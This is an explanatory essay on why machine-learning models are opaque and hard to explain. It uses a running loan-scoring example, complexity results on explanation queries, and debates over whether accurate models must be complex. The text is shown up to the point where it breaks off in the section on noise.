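# Opacity in machine learning: why complex models are hard to explain, and when it is acceptable to use them unexplained

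## What it means for a model to be opaque

In machine learning, a computer fits a program to examples, so nobody has to write the program's rules by hand. The result is a model, a function that turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a score. A model is opaque to people who lack the facts they would need to understand why it gives its outputs. Many models in use are opaque even to the people who made them. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that computer scientists struggle to say why a system gave the output it did.

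Doctors use opaque models to read scans, courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and physicists to sort particle collisions. Philosophers first worried about opacity in computer simulations, and over the past decade the worry has spread to machine learning. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about how much of the opacity anyone can remove, and about whether people may use an unexplained model because, for example, it is accurate or nobody will get hurt if it is wrong.

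### Three models for one loan application

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She earns $30,000 a year, owes $12,000, has held her job for two years and missed one payment in the past year. Each of these four facts is a feature, one piece of information in a model's input. The simplest model the bank might use is a points table.

| Feature | Rule | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 point for each full $1,000 | 30 |
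| Time in current job | 4 points for each year | 8 |
| Debt | minus 1 point for each full $1,000 | −12 |
| Missed payments in the past year | minus 10 points for each | −10 |
| Total | the bank lends at 20 or more | 16 |

She is four points short. The points per feature and the pass mark are the model's parameters, which stay the same for every applicant once the model is trained. In training, a computer picks these numbers so that the totals best separate past borrowers who repaid from those who did not. Anyone can then work out by hand why the bank refused her and what would have changed the result: $4,000 more income, $4,000 less debt, another year in the job, or no missed payment.

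A decision tree does the same work with a series of two-way splits. The bank's tree might first separate applicants who missed a payment in the past year from those who did not. On the branch for those who missed one, it refuses anyone who owes more than $10,000 and approves everyone else. The tree also refuses the applicant, but for a different reason. Her income isn't used on her branch, and she would have got the loan if she had paid off $2,000 of her debt. Training a tree means choosing which features to split on and where to put the cuts. People can follow how a tree arrives at its predictions, at least when it is small, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) note in *Philosophy of science at sea*.

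The third model is a neural network, which passes the four numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant called a bias. In a common design, it then replaces a negative sum with zero before passing the number to the next layer. Suppose the bank's network has two layers of 100 neurons between input and output, which gives it 10,701 parameters (weights and biases). For this applicant the output is 0.81, an estimated 81% chance that she will repay. The bank lends at 0.90 and above, so it refuses her a third time.

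Nobody chooses those 10,701 numbers one by one. A computer runs the network on records of past loans and measures the error with a loss function. A standard choice, which Boge and Grünke describe in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what really happened. For a borrower who did repay, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Calculus then yields the gradient, g, which lists for every parameter how fast the average loss rises as that parameter rises. The computer moves all the parameters a small step the other way:

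θ′ = θ − εg

Here θ is the parameters before the step, θ′ is the parameters after it, and ε is the step size. The computer repeats this step many times. The loan network is tiny by current standards. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) reports that a typical model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions, far too many for anyone to watch the adjustments as they happen.

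### Opaque to whom, and when

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on knowledge of it. Much of the literature starts from this definition. The relevant elements vary with the process and the person. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another would leave out as trivial.

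On this definition, opacity is a relation between a model and a person. The points table is opaque to the applicant when she opens the bank's letter, but not to the loan officer, who has the table. If the officer shows it to her, it stops being opaque to her too, though the table hasn't changed. Calling a model "opaque" is therefore incomplete unless we specify to whom. The definition is also strict, since not knowing just one element is enough to make a model opaque to someone. Humphreys remarks in a footnote that one could also define partial and full opacity, but he doesn't define them.

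What people need to know about a model depends on their role. A developer who does not know why a model makes mistakes may be unable to fix it, and a user such as the loan officer may not know when to overrule it. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, may be unable to contest a refusal, and a regulator may be unable to check that the bank had lawful grounds for refusing.

Humphreys has a stronger notion too. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone who could not know all the relevant elements, given the kind of being they are. Boge and Grünke add a further level, *fundamental* opacity, for a process that would be opaque to any agent whatever. They write the three levels out in logic. Leaving aside a term for the agent's nature, and writing "missing" for "relevant to X, and unknown to X at time t", the definitions run:

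- Opaque to X at t: there is an element that is missing.
- Essentially opaque to X: at every time t, there is an element that is missing.
- Fundamentally opaque: for every agent X and every time t, there is an element that is missing.

The formulas are slightly too broad. Boge and Grünke replace "cannot know" with "never knows" because what is impossible never happens, but many possible things never happen either. An applicant who could have asked for the points table but never did lacks the relevant elements at every time, so the table would count as essentially opaque to her. Boge's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* avoids this problem by restating the levels: someone does not know all the elements, someone cannot know them all, or no one can.

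Boge and Grünke attribute the opacity of neural networks to human limits, and compare them with the simulation software of the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. That software has about a million lines of code, and perhaps a hundred million once translated into machine instructions. No human will ever review all of it. But the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace once imagined an intelligence vast enough to calculate the whole future of the universe, and such an intelligence could review every line. It could also follow a neural network, because fixed rules determine every step from input to output. For a candidate case of fundamental opacity, Boge and Grünke have to turn to Bohmian quantum theory, in which a particle has an exact velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal.

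The opacity of a network therefore depends on human limits, and there is something to find out about how the network works. This is encouraging for researchers, but it helps the bank less, because its staff have those limits.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch

In a 2016 article that much of the later work relies on, Jenna Burrell named three sources of opacity, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises. A company or a state may keep a system secret on purpose. A person may lack the technical skill to understand the system, since reading code is a specialist's job. Or the way a learned model works may not match the way people reason. Burrell describes this last source as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in high dimensions, meaning over a great many quantities at once, and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

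Only the mismatch has to do with complexity. If the bank keeps its points table secret, the table is opaque to the applicant, even though it has only four lines. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity", meaning that the institution could find out the reasons but does not pass them on. A well-known real case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classes it as a simple statistical model that is opaque only because of trade secrecy, and argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if the company disclosed it. When a defendant's challenge reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the judges could not verify the method. They allowed courts to keep using the tool, with written warnings, as long as its score did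 not determine the sentence.

A model just as simple can also be opaque to people who lack the skill to read it. Written as computer code, the bank's decision tree is a few short lines, but an applicant who has never seen code can't understand them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) cautions that users' practical limits are not all due to illiteracy. A loan officer with forty applications to clear before lunch has little time to study the model, so is not much better placed to understand it than the applicant.

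Suppose the bank publishes its network in full and a skilled engineer studies it. Secrecy and lack of skill are no longer obstacles, but the engineer still cannot say why the applicant scored 0.81. Humphreys's definition was meant to capture this kind of opacity, and *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats Burrell's mismatch as a variant of it.

The sources of opacity call for different remedies. A disclosure law would remove most of COMPAS's opacity but little of the network's. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* proposes that systems able to explain themselves could help with both lack of skill and mismatch. This seems right for lack of skill, because an expert can compare the plain-language explanation with the code. The proposal is much harder to check for mismatch, because the expert has no independent account to compare the explanation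 with.

### Every parameter and still no explanation

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and asks what a competent person with full access to a system might still not know. She answers by dividing transparency into three kinds of knowledge.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Large climate models can lose it over time as programmers add patches that make the program work but have no principled basis, until it is hard to state the rule the whole program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists relied on two standard software packages for the same calculation and discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when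 the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could find that fault by reading the program.

Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. The loan example supports this even for the simplest model. Suppose the applicant owes $1,200 but a clerk typed $12,000. The officer knows the points table by heart and can read the code that applies it, but cannot explain the refusal until someone checks the data entered that day. With the correct figure, the applicant would have scored 27 points and received the loan.

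A network lacks functional transparency. Creel observes that someone with the input and all the weights could trace the response of every neuron and predict the output. In the bank's network this takes 10,500 multiplications. A clerk who needed ten seconds for each would finish in about 29 hours and get 0.81, the same output as the computer. The clerk would still not know why the network separates good borrowers from bad ones, or how much any neuron contributed. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Creel objects that following one path from one input to one output does not make the whole model transparent.

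A much smaller network shows what is missing. Boge and Grünke use one with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. It has nine parameters. One setting that works gives these rules:

- The first hidden neuron adds the two inputs.
- The second adds them and subtracts 1, with zero in place of a negative result.
- The output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's.

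Anyone can work out all four possible outputs in a minute. Seeing why the network succeeds takes a little longer. The first neuron counts the ones, the second is active only when there are two of them, and the subtraction then cancels the count. The nine parameters don't include this explanation, so somebody had to study them to find it. Nobody has a comparable explanation for the loan network's 10,701 parameters. Boge notes that even in small networks the role of each unit is unclear at first, so size is only part of the cause of opacity.

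What a network has learned from its data can also be opaque. Boge recounts a 2018 experiment in which the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek studied a network that sorted records of particle collisions. They suspected that it relied on the masses of short-lived particles, which physicists also use to sort collisions. When they statistically removed the information about mass from the data, the network failed. They needed the experiment to learn this, even though they could inspect the network itself.

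### Interpretable, explainable, transparent

Writers use all three of these words for the opposite of opaque, but disagree on how they differ. Beisbart and Räz treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as one idea, because neither computer scientists nor philosophers have settled on a systematic distinction. Other writers do distinguish them, but in different ways. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) treats interpretability as a quality that a model has by design, which lets people reason about its behaviour without extra tools. The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) associates interpretability with how a model works inside, and explainability with why it made a particular decision.

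Writers also disagree about which term is the most general. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) treats explainability and interpretability as components of transparency, while Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, put explainability at the top. They later had to add a correction because they had defined "explainability" with a definition originally given for "interpretability". "Transparent" is perhaps the most ambiguous of the three terms. A bank that publishes its network's 10,701 parameters has been transparent in the everyday sense, but the network still lacks what Creel calls functional transparency.

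The labels matter less than whether a person can follow the model itself or needs a separate account of it. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly, like the points table or the small tree. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. For the loan network, such a method might fit a small points table to the network's outputs for people very similar to the applicant, and the bank could then tell her that her debt counted most against her.

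That statement might be wrong, so somebody has to check its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what the network does. Beisbart and Räz cite a warning from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that post-hoc explanations are often unreliable and can mislead. Rudin would rather people build models they can understand in the first place. How much accuracy this would sacrifice depends on whether accurate models have to be complex, which researchers dispute. An officer who reads the applicant her line of the points table does not need to check faithfulness, because the table is the model.

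## How complexity makes a model harder to explain

People use the word "complexity" for at least five properties, and a model can have one of them without the others. Blaming the loan network's opacity on its complexity therefore leaves unclear which property is responsible.

- The number of parameters is five in the points table (four rates and a pass mark) and 10,701 in the network.
- Depth is the number of calculations that have to happen one after another. The points table needs a single sum, while the network puts its numbers through three rounds of weights.
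- Non-linearity means that equal changes in a feature do not always have equal effects. A bank might give a point for each $1,000 of income up to $50,000 and nothing above that.
- Features interact when the effect of one depends on another. In the bank's tree, a debt of $12,000 is fatal to someone who missed a payment and may be harmless to someone who didn't. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs that might interact.
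- A concept can spread over many units. A network might represent "living beyond her means" as a pattern across dozens of neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns. No single neuron then stands for the concept, and researchers need special methods to find it.

A points table with 10,000 features has many parameters, but it has only one step and no interactions. The network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 has only nine parameters, but its inputs interact, so whether switching one on raises or lowers the output depends entirely on the other.

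### Running a model by hand

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposed three tests of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person could run it by hand in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand how its training behaves, for example because they can prove that training always arrives at the same parameters. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, can pass all three tests if it is small and its features are familiar. Deep networks fail the third test because nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem.

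Simulatability depends on size, which Lipton points out can mean either the size of the whole model or the amount of computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree with 20 questions in a row can have more than a million endings. An officer could take one applicant through it in a couple of minutes but could never take in the whole tree. For this reason Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are interpretable by nature, and argues that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Researchers still design models to be simulatable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its decision trees for this reason.

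Decomposability can fail even in a model with a handful of parameters. A weight means little if its feature is an obscure mixture of other measurements, and even a weight on a familiar feature can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Presumably frail people are more likely to get vaccinated, so leaving out those features can make the vaccine appear to raise the risk. Linear models also often need heavily processed features to get near a network's accuracy, so a bank that replaces its network with a linear model may find the arithmetic easier to follow but the inputs harder to interpret.

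The points above describe what a person could do with a model in principle. Experiments are needed to test whether people actually find simpler models easier to follow.

### The case for blaming size

Lipton's tests can show that a model is opaque, but not which of its properties makes it opaque. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, suggests finding out by adding one property of deep networks to a small model that everyone considers transparent and checking whether the model becomes opaque.

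Søgaard tries this with five properties of deep networks. They are large and non-linear. They are continuous, meaning they compute with smoothly varying quantities and not just with yes and no. They are "instrumental", in that nobody has given their parameters a meaning. Finally, they are trained incrementally, with the computer adjusting the parameters on one small batch of examples after another.

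Søgaard also distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. Søgaard concludes that, of the five properties, only size makes a network inference-opaque and only incremental training makes it training-opaque.

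Anyone can follow a small decision tree, but nobody can follow one with a million nested conditions, even though only the size is different. The same is true of models that just add up evidence. In a 50-word film review, a person can see that four positive words outweigh two negative ones. In a long enough review there would be thousands of words on each side, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Yet these huge models need not be training-opaque, because each parameter can be a simple statistic of the training data that anyone could recompute. With incremental training it is the other way round. A network with two parameters is easy to follow, but their values may depend on the order in which thousands of examples arrived, and usually nobody has kept a record of that order. (Søgaard exempts methods that provably reach the same result in any order.)

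Many writers blame non-linearity instead. Søgaard replies with an example in which one non-linear step follows another:

- f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and otherwise f(x) = x.
- g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and otherwise g(x) = f(x).

A reader can work out that the result is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. No one could follow a long chain of such steps, but Søgaard attributes that to its size. He replies similarly to the point about neurons without a given meaning. Physicists treat mass as one quantity although it is the product of volume and density, and a neuron that combines two inputs is no more mysterious. A neuron that combines thousands of inputs is hard to understand, but again because there are so many.

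Søgaard argues against blaming the combination of these properties. Some other learning methods, such as random forests trained in small batches, are also large, instrumental and incremental, and small versions of them are transparent. The literature seems to contain no small model that is inference-opaque, so Søgaard proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exists, but admits that this is not a proof.

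The argument establishes that size alone is enough to make a model opaque. A bank whose problem needs 100,000 parameters won't escape opacity by choosing a tree or a linear model, or by rounding a network's weights to yes and no. But a cautious reader might doubt that nothing else matters, because the argument counts depth and interactions as "size" whenever they make a model hard to understand. The nine-parameter network takes longer to understand than a points table with nine entries because its inputs interact, and the number of parameters doesn't capture that difference. Søgaard concedes in a footnote that parameters can play more or less complex roles.

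### Three questions about one decision

The form of a model also affects how quickly the difficulty grows as the model gets bigger. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied this by working out how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's output. They considered models whose features and outputs are all yes or no, and asked three questions:

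- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change for the output to flip?
- What is the smallest set of this input's features that settles the output, whatever the other features are?
- With some features held fixed, how many of the ways of filling in the rest does the model accept?

In one hypothetical example, a journal uses a model to reject papers. The editor could tell an author the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, such as improving the motivation and deleting two formulas. Or the editor could say that the paper has more than ten pages in small type, which is enough for rejection whatever its content. The editor could also answer the counting question by saying that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that don't cite it.

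A model might score loan applicants as 3a + 2b + c and approve those who score 5 or more, where a could stand for a steady job, b for owning a home and c for having savings. Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. An applicant with only a scores 3 and needs 2 more points. Gaining b would add 2, gaining c would add 1, and losing a would lower the score. To find the fewest changes that would get the applicant approved, the computer sorts the features by how much changing each one would raise the score, then works down the list until the applicant passes. Here, adding b is enough. This shortcut is safe because each feature's points are simply added together, so no other set of changes can raise the score more than the same number taken from the top of the list. It would work just as well with thousands of features.

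The same sorting shows that lacking b is enough for a refusal, because the highest possible score without b is 3 + 1 = 4. The counting question can be answered by listing all eight possible applicants, of whom the model accepts the two who have both a and b. Such listing soon becomes impractical as features are added, since 50 features allow more than a thousand trillion combinations.

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem.

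- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take far longer. The hardest of them are NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for everything in NP, and most researchers believe that there isn't one.
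- #P contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find out how many solutions there are.

Barceló and colleagues compared perceptrons, decision diagrams and multilayer networks. A perceptron is a weighted sum with a pass mark, like the example above. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches can rejoin and which never tests the same feature twice on one path. The multilayer networks are the same type as the bank's.

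| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of features that settles it | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of inputs accepted | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a tree, the smallest change that would reverse the result is easy to find. The computer goes to every ending with the opposite result, counts how many of the applicant's answers would have to change to reach it, and picks the lowest count. The smallest settling set, meaning the fewest features whose values fix the result, is harder to find. The number of candidate sets doubles with every added feature, and no known method avoids searching through a great many of them. The problem is harder still for networks, because even checking one proposed set means confirming that no combination of values for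 the other features would change the result. This puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if a computer could do checks of that kind in a single step.

Sorting input changes by their effect fails for networks because the effect of one change can depend on the others, so there may be no fixed ranking. If both inputs of the nine-parameter network are 0, switching on either one flips the output, but switching on both leaves it unchanged.

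A fast method for finding the smallest change to an input that flips a network's output is unlikely to exist. A neuron can add up n yes-or-no inputs, subtract n − 1 and replace a negative result with zero, so that it outputs 1 only if every input is 1. Another neuron can compute "not" by outputting 1 minus its input. These two parts are enough to build a network that computes any logical formula. Suppose a town wants to post guards on as few street corners as possible so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. A network can have one feature for each corner and output "yes" when every street has a guard. With no guards the output is "no", and the smallest change that flips it is to post guards on the smallest set of corners that covers every street. This problem, known as vertex cover, is NP-complete, so a fast method for networks would give a fast method for every problem in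 NP.

Counting is easier for perceptrons than for networks, although the two look equally hard in the table. If a perceptron's points are small whole numbers, a computer can go through the features one at a time and tally how many combinations reach each total. If they aren't, it can still approximate the count quickly. Under standard assumptions, networks allow neither a quick approximation nor a quick exact count when the numbers are small.

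The effect of depth is harder to assess, because the network problems are already this hard with only a few layers. Using a finer scale of difficulty, Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. Their proof limits the number of digits in the weights and assumes that the levels of the finer scale are distinct, which nobody has proved.

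These results qualify Søgaard's conclusion. Size may be enough to make a model opaque, but the model's form also affects what people can still find out about it. As a perceptron and a network with the same number of parameters grow, the smallest change stays easy to find in the perceptron but can become infeasible to find in the network.

These results are about how hard the questions are for a computer to answer, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have captured what people mean by interpretability. A computer can quickly find the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision of a tree with a million branches, but no person could read that tree. If the bank recorded its four features as yes or no, there would be only 16 possible applicants. A computer could then answer all three questions about the 10,701-parameter network by trying every applicant, but the network would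 still be opaque. The analysis also concerns the worst case, and the networks that people train may be easier to analyze.

### Votes among models, and questions about every applicant

Practitioners often combine many decision trees into an ensemble, such as a random forest, whose trees vote on the prediction. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show that this voting can remove the advantage of using simple models. Finding the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction takes polynomial time for one tree but is NP-complete for an ensemble, even if every tree in it is tiny.

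An ensemble is easier for a computer to explain when it has few trees. If k trees have m endings each, a computer can go through all m^k ways of picking one ending from each tree. Three trees with 100 endings each give a million combinations, which is manageable. A hundred trees with only three endings each give about 5 × 10^47. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. Shallow trees do better on Lipton's test of simulatability, though, because a person can run them more easily. So the best ensemble for a computer generating explanations may not be the best for a person reading the model.

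Linear models lose their advantage even sooner, because finding the smallest change is NP-complete with just two of them. Suppose one model approves totals of at least 100, the other approves totals of at most 100, and an applicant has to satisfy both. The total must then be exactly 100. Choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to an exact target is called subset sum, a classic NP-complete problem that Bassan and colleagues use in their proof. A single network already lacks the advantage that a single linear model has, and combining networks causes no similar jump in difficulty, because several networks and a vote are equivalent to one larger network.

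A regulator may care less about one applicant than about which features the bank's model ever uses. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that determines one decision with how hard it is to find the smallest set that determines every decision.

| Model | One decision | Every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
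| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems where a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no, rather than yes. Questions about every decision a model makes are harder than questions about a single decision for perceptrons, as one would expect, but easier for trees and networks.

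The reason is that a single decision can have an enormous number of settling sets from which no feature can be dropped, and any of them could be the smallest. The model as a whole has exactly one such set, made up of the features that affect at least one decision. A computer can find it by going through the features in any order and dropping each one that never affects a decision.

With a perceptron, it is hard to tell whether a feature ever matters. In the model that scores 3a + 2b + c and approves at 5, savings (c) could change the decision only for an applicant whose other features add up to exactly 4. But a and b can only add up to 0, 2, 3 or 5, so c never changes a decision, even though the formula gives a point for it. This is easy to check with three features, but with hundreds it requires finding out whether some combination of the others can add up to a particular total, which is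 subset sum again. People who can see every weight in a linear model can therefore still misunderstand what it does overall.

### How short a complete explanation can be

Most people who want an explanation want a short one. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full-page one. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

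The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which measures how far the data can be shortened without any loss. A very short program can produce a million repetitions of "01", but almost certainly no such program can produce the results of a million coin tosses.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the original. Rao proves that if the explanation's shortest program is shorter than the original's by more than a fixed constant, the two give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is short. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the original, so the original's shortest program could not be longer than the explanation's.

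This is nearly true by definition and easy to overinterpret. "Simpler" here means having a shorter program, not fewer parameters. If the loan network approved exactly the same people as the points table, the table would describe its decisions perfectly, despite the network's 10,701 parameters. No general method can compute a model's Kolmogorov complexity, so the bank couldn't use the theorem to find out whether such a summary exists. The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement between the model and a simpler explanation, and that disagreement might concern someone who will never apply for a loan.

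Rao derives larger errors for a model whose answers are random, as if someone had tossed a coin for each possible input. Any explanation up to about 18% of the length of the full list of answers gets at least a quarter of them wrong. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the list, which is too strong, because a program could store 90% of the list, answer "no" to everything else, and be wrong at most 10% of the time. In any case, a bank would have no use for a model whose answers were random.

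For models whose output changes smoothly, Rao suggests dividing the inputs into a grid and recording one output for each cell. With ten divisions per feature, four features need 10,000 entries and twenty need 10^20. These counts are upper limits on the length of an explanation, and a shorter one may exist. For example, a weighted sum of twenty features is smooth, and it can be described with twenty weights.

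Rao also shows that explanations can be much shorter when they cover only some of the inputs. Søgaard's two-step function takes three formulas to describe in full, but for inputs up to 15 the output equals the input.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the picture. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to work out, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the model gives to every output. They measure performance by log-perplexity, the same quantity as the loss in the loan network's training. For an input x with right answer y, they prove that

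−log Q(y|x) + L + 2 log(L + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y, L is the length of the explanation in bits, C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Apart from the small terms, log-perplexity plus explanation length is at least the complexity of the task. The same holds on average over many inputs.

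The inequality makes sense if we think of the explanation as part of a compressed copy of the right answer. A program can recover the model's probabilities from the explanation. Standard coding methods use these probabilities to give likely answers short codes, so the program can identify the right answer from a code about as long as the log-perplexity. Together, the explanation and the code produce the right answer from the input, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. For example, suppose no program under a million bits can produce the right image from a prompt, and the model's log-perplexity is 300,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation then needs roughly 700,000 bits, or about 100,000 characters of plain text.

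Suzuki and Wang conclude that we can't have a complex task, a good model, a short explanation and complete faithfulness all at once, and that in most applications we should give up complete faithfulness. They note that a model's published code and parameters are a completely faithful explanation of it. But the parameters of a model with 7 billion of them, at 8 bits each, take up 56 billion bits, and a person reading day and night could read only about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, someone could read the loan network's parameters (at 16 bits each) in about 22 minutes and still not understand how the network works. An explanation has to be short for people to understand it, but a short explanation can still be impossible to understand.

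The inequality requires less explanation than the 56 billion bits might suggest. A program can always contain the answer it prints, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. For a chatbot's one-page reply, the inequality never requires much more than a page of explanation, and for a bank's yes or no it requires almost nothing. Treating thousands of prompts as one long input would give a stricter limit, because a single explanation would have to account for all the replies. The complexity of real tasks is also uncertain, because nobody can compute C(y|x) in practice. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language is complex, on the grounds that computers wrote poor text until very large models appeared.

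Neither Rao's theorem nor this inequality rules out a short explanation that is right about part of what a model does. The loan applicant, for example, doesn't need to know the network's probability for every possible borrower if she only wants to know whether paying off $2,000 of her debt would have got her the loan. The bank can find that out by running the network again with the smaller debt. Suzuki and Wang leave to future work the question of how much shorter an explanation can be if it is allowed to be slightly unfaithful.

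## Whether accurate models have to be complex

The bank could admit that nobody can explain its network but keep using it because it predicts better than a points table. This defence assumes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which exists only if complex models both predict better than simple ones and are harder to understand. The bank could switch to a simple model without losing accuracy if complex models predicted no better. If simple models were no easier to understand, switching wouldn't help anyone understand the bank's decisions.

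In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case that accurate prediction generally takes complex methods. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, included a chart in a call for research on explainable AI. The chart depicted learning methods as less accurate the easier they were to explain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no scale. Rudin calls it a myth that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and ease of explanation. When the features already have a clear meaning, like income or a number of arrests, neural networks are often not significantly more accurate than much simpler models such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

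### One set of borrowers, many good models

In 2018 the US credit-scoring company FICO released borrowers' records, each with 23 features, for a competition. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would default, and then explain it. The organisers hadn't expected that anyone could build an accurate interpretable model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) later compared several kinds of model on these records.

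| Model | Accuracy on new borrowers |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% |

Each figure varied by about two percentage points across ten test sets, so their order means little. A single decision tree with only seven leaves also reached about 72%, and a computer found it in eight seconds.

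*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of datasets. Rudin suspects that published results exaggerate the remaining differences, because journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains. Researchers therefore have a motive to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

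Breiman had a name for the fact that many models can fit the same data about equally well. He called it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four accounts of a murder all seem reasonable. The *Rashomon set* collects these models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it as

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the kind of model under consideration, L(f) is the share of training records that model f gets wrong, f* is the model in F with the fewest errors, and θ is the extra error allowed. If the best decision tree gets 27% of borrowers wrong and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that gets at most 28% wrong.

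Models of similar accuracy can work very differently. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's error rose. Scrambling the share of available credit that borrowers had already used raised the error of logistic regression by 23%, but made no difference to the two-layer additive model. Two banks with equally accurate models might therefore refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and neither reason would have to be what actually causes defaults.

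Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to dispute Breiman's premise, arguing that if very many models are accurate, some of them are probably simple. If every complex model has a simple model close to it, then a large enough Rashomon set, which contains only accurate models, must include simple ones. Similarly, if every point in a country is within five kilometres of a post office, any district big enough to hold four separate circles of that radius must contain at least four post offices, one in each circle. The points correspond to complex models, the post offices to simple models, and the district to the Rashomon set.

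The argument depends on every complex model having a simple model close to it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues consider this reasonable for tabular data, because small decision trees can approximate larger ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) likewise treats a large Rashomon set as proof that simple, accurate models exist, but only "under suitable assumptions".

### What noise does

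Semenova and colleagues attribute the large number of equally good models to noise, meaning chance in the outcomes. For example, whether a borrower repays depends partly on illnesses and layoffs that none of the features record.

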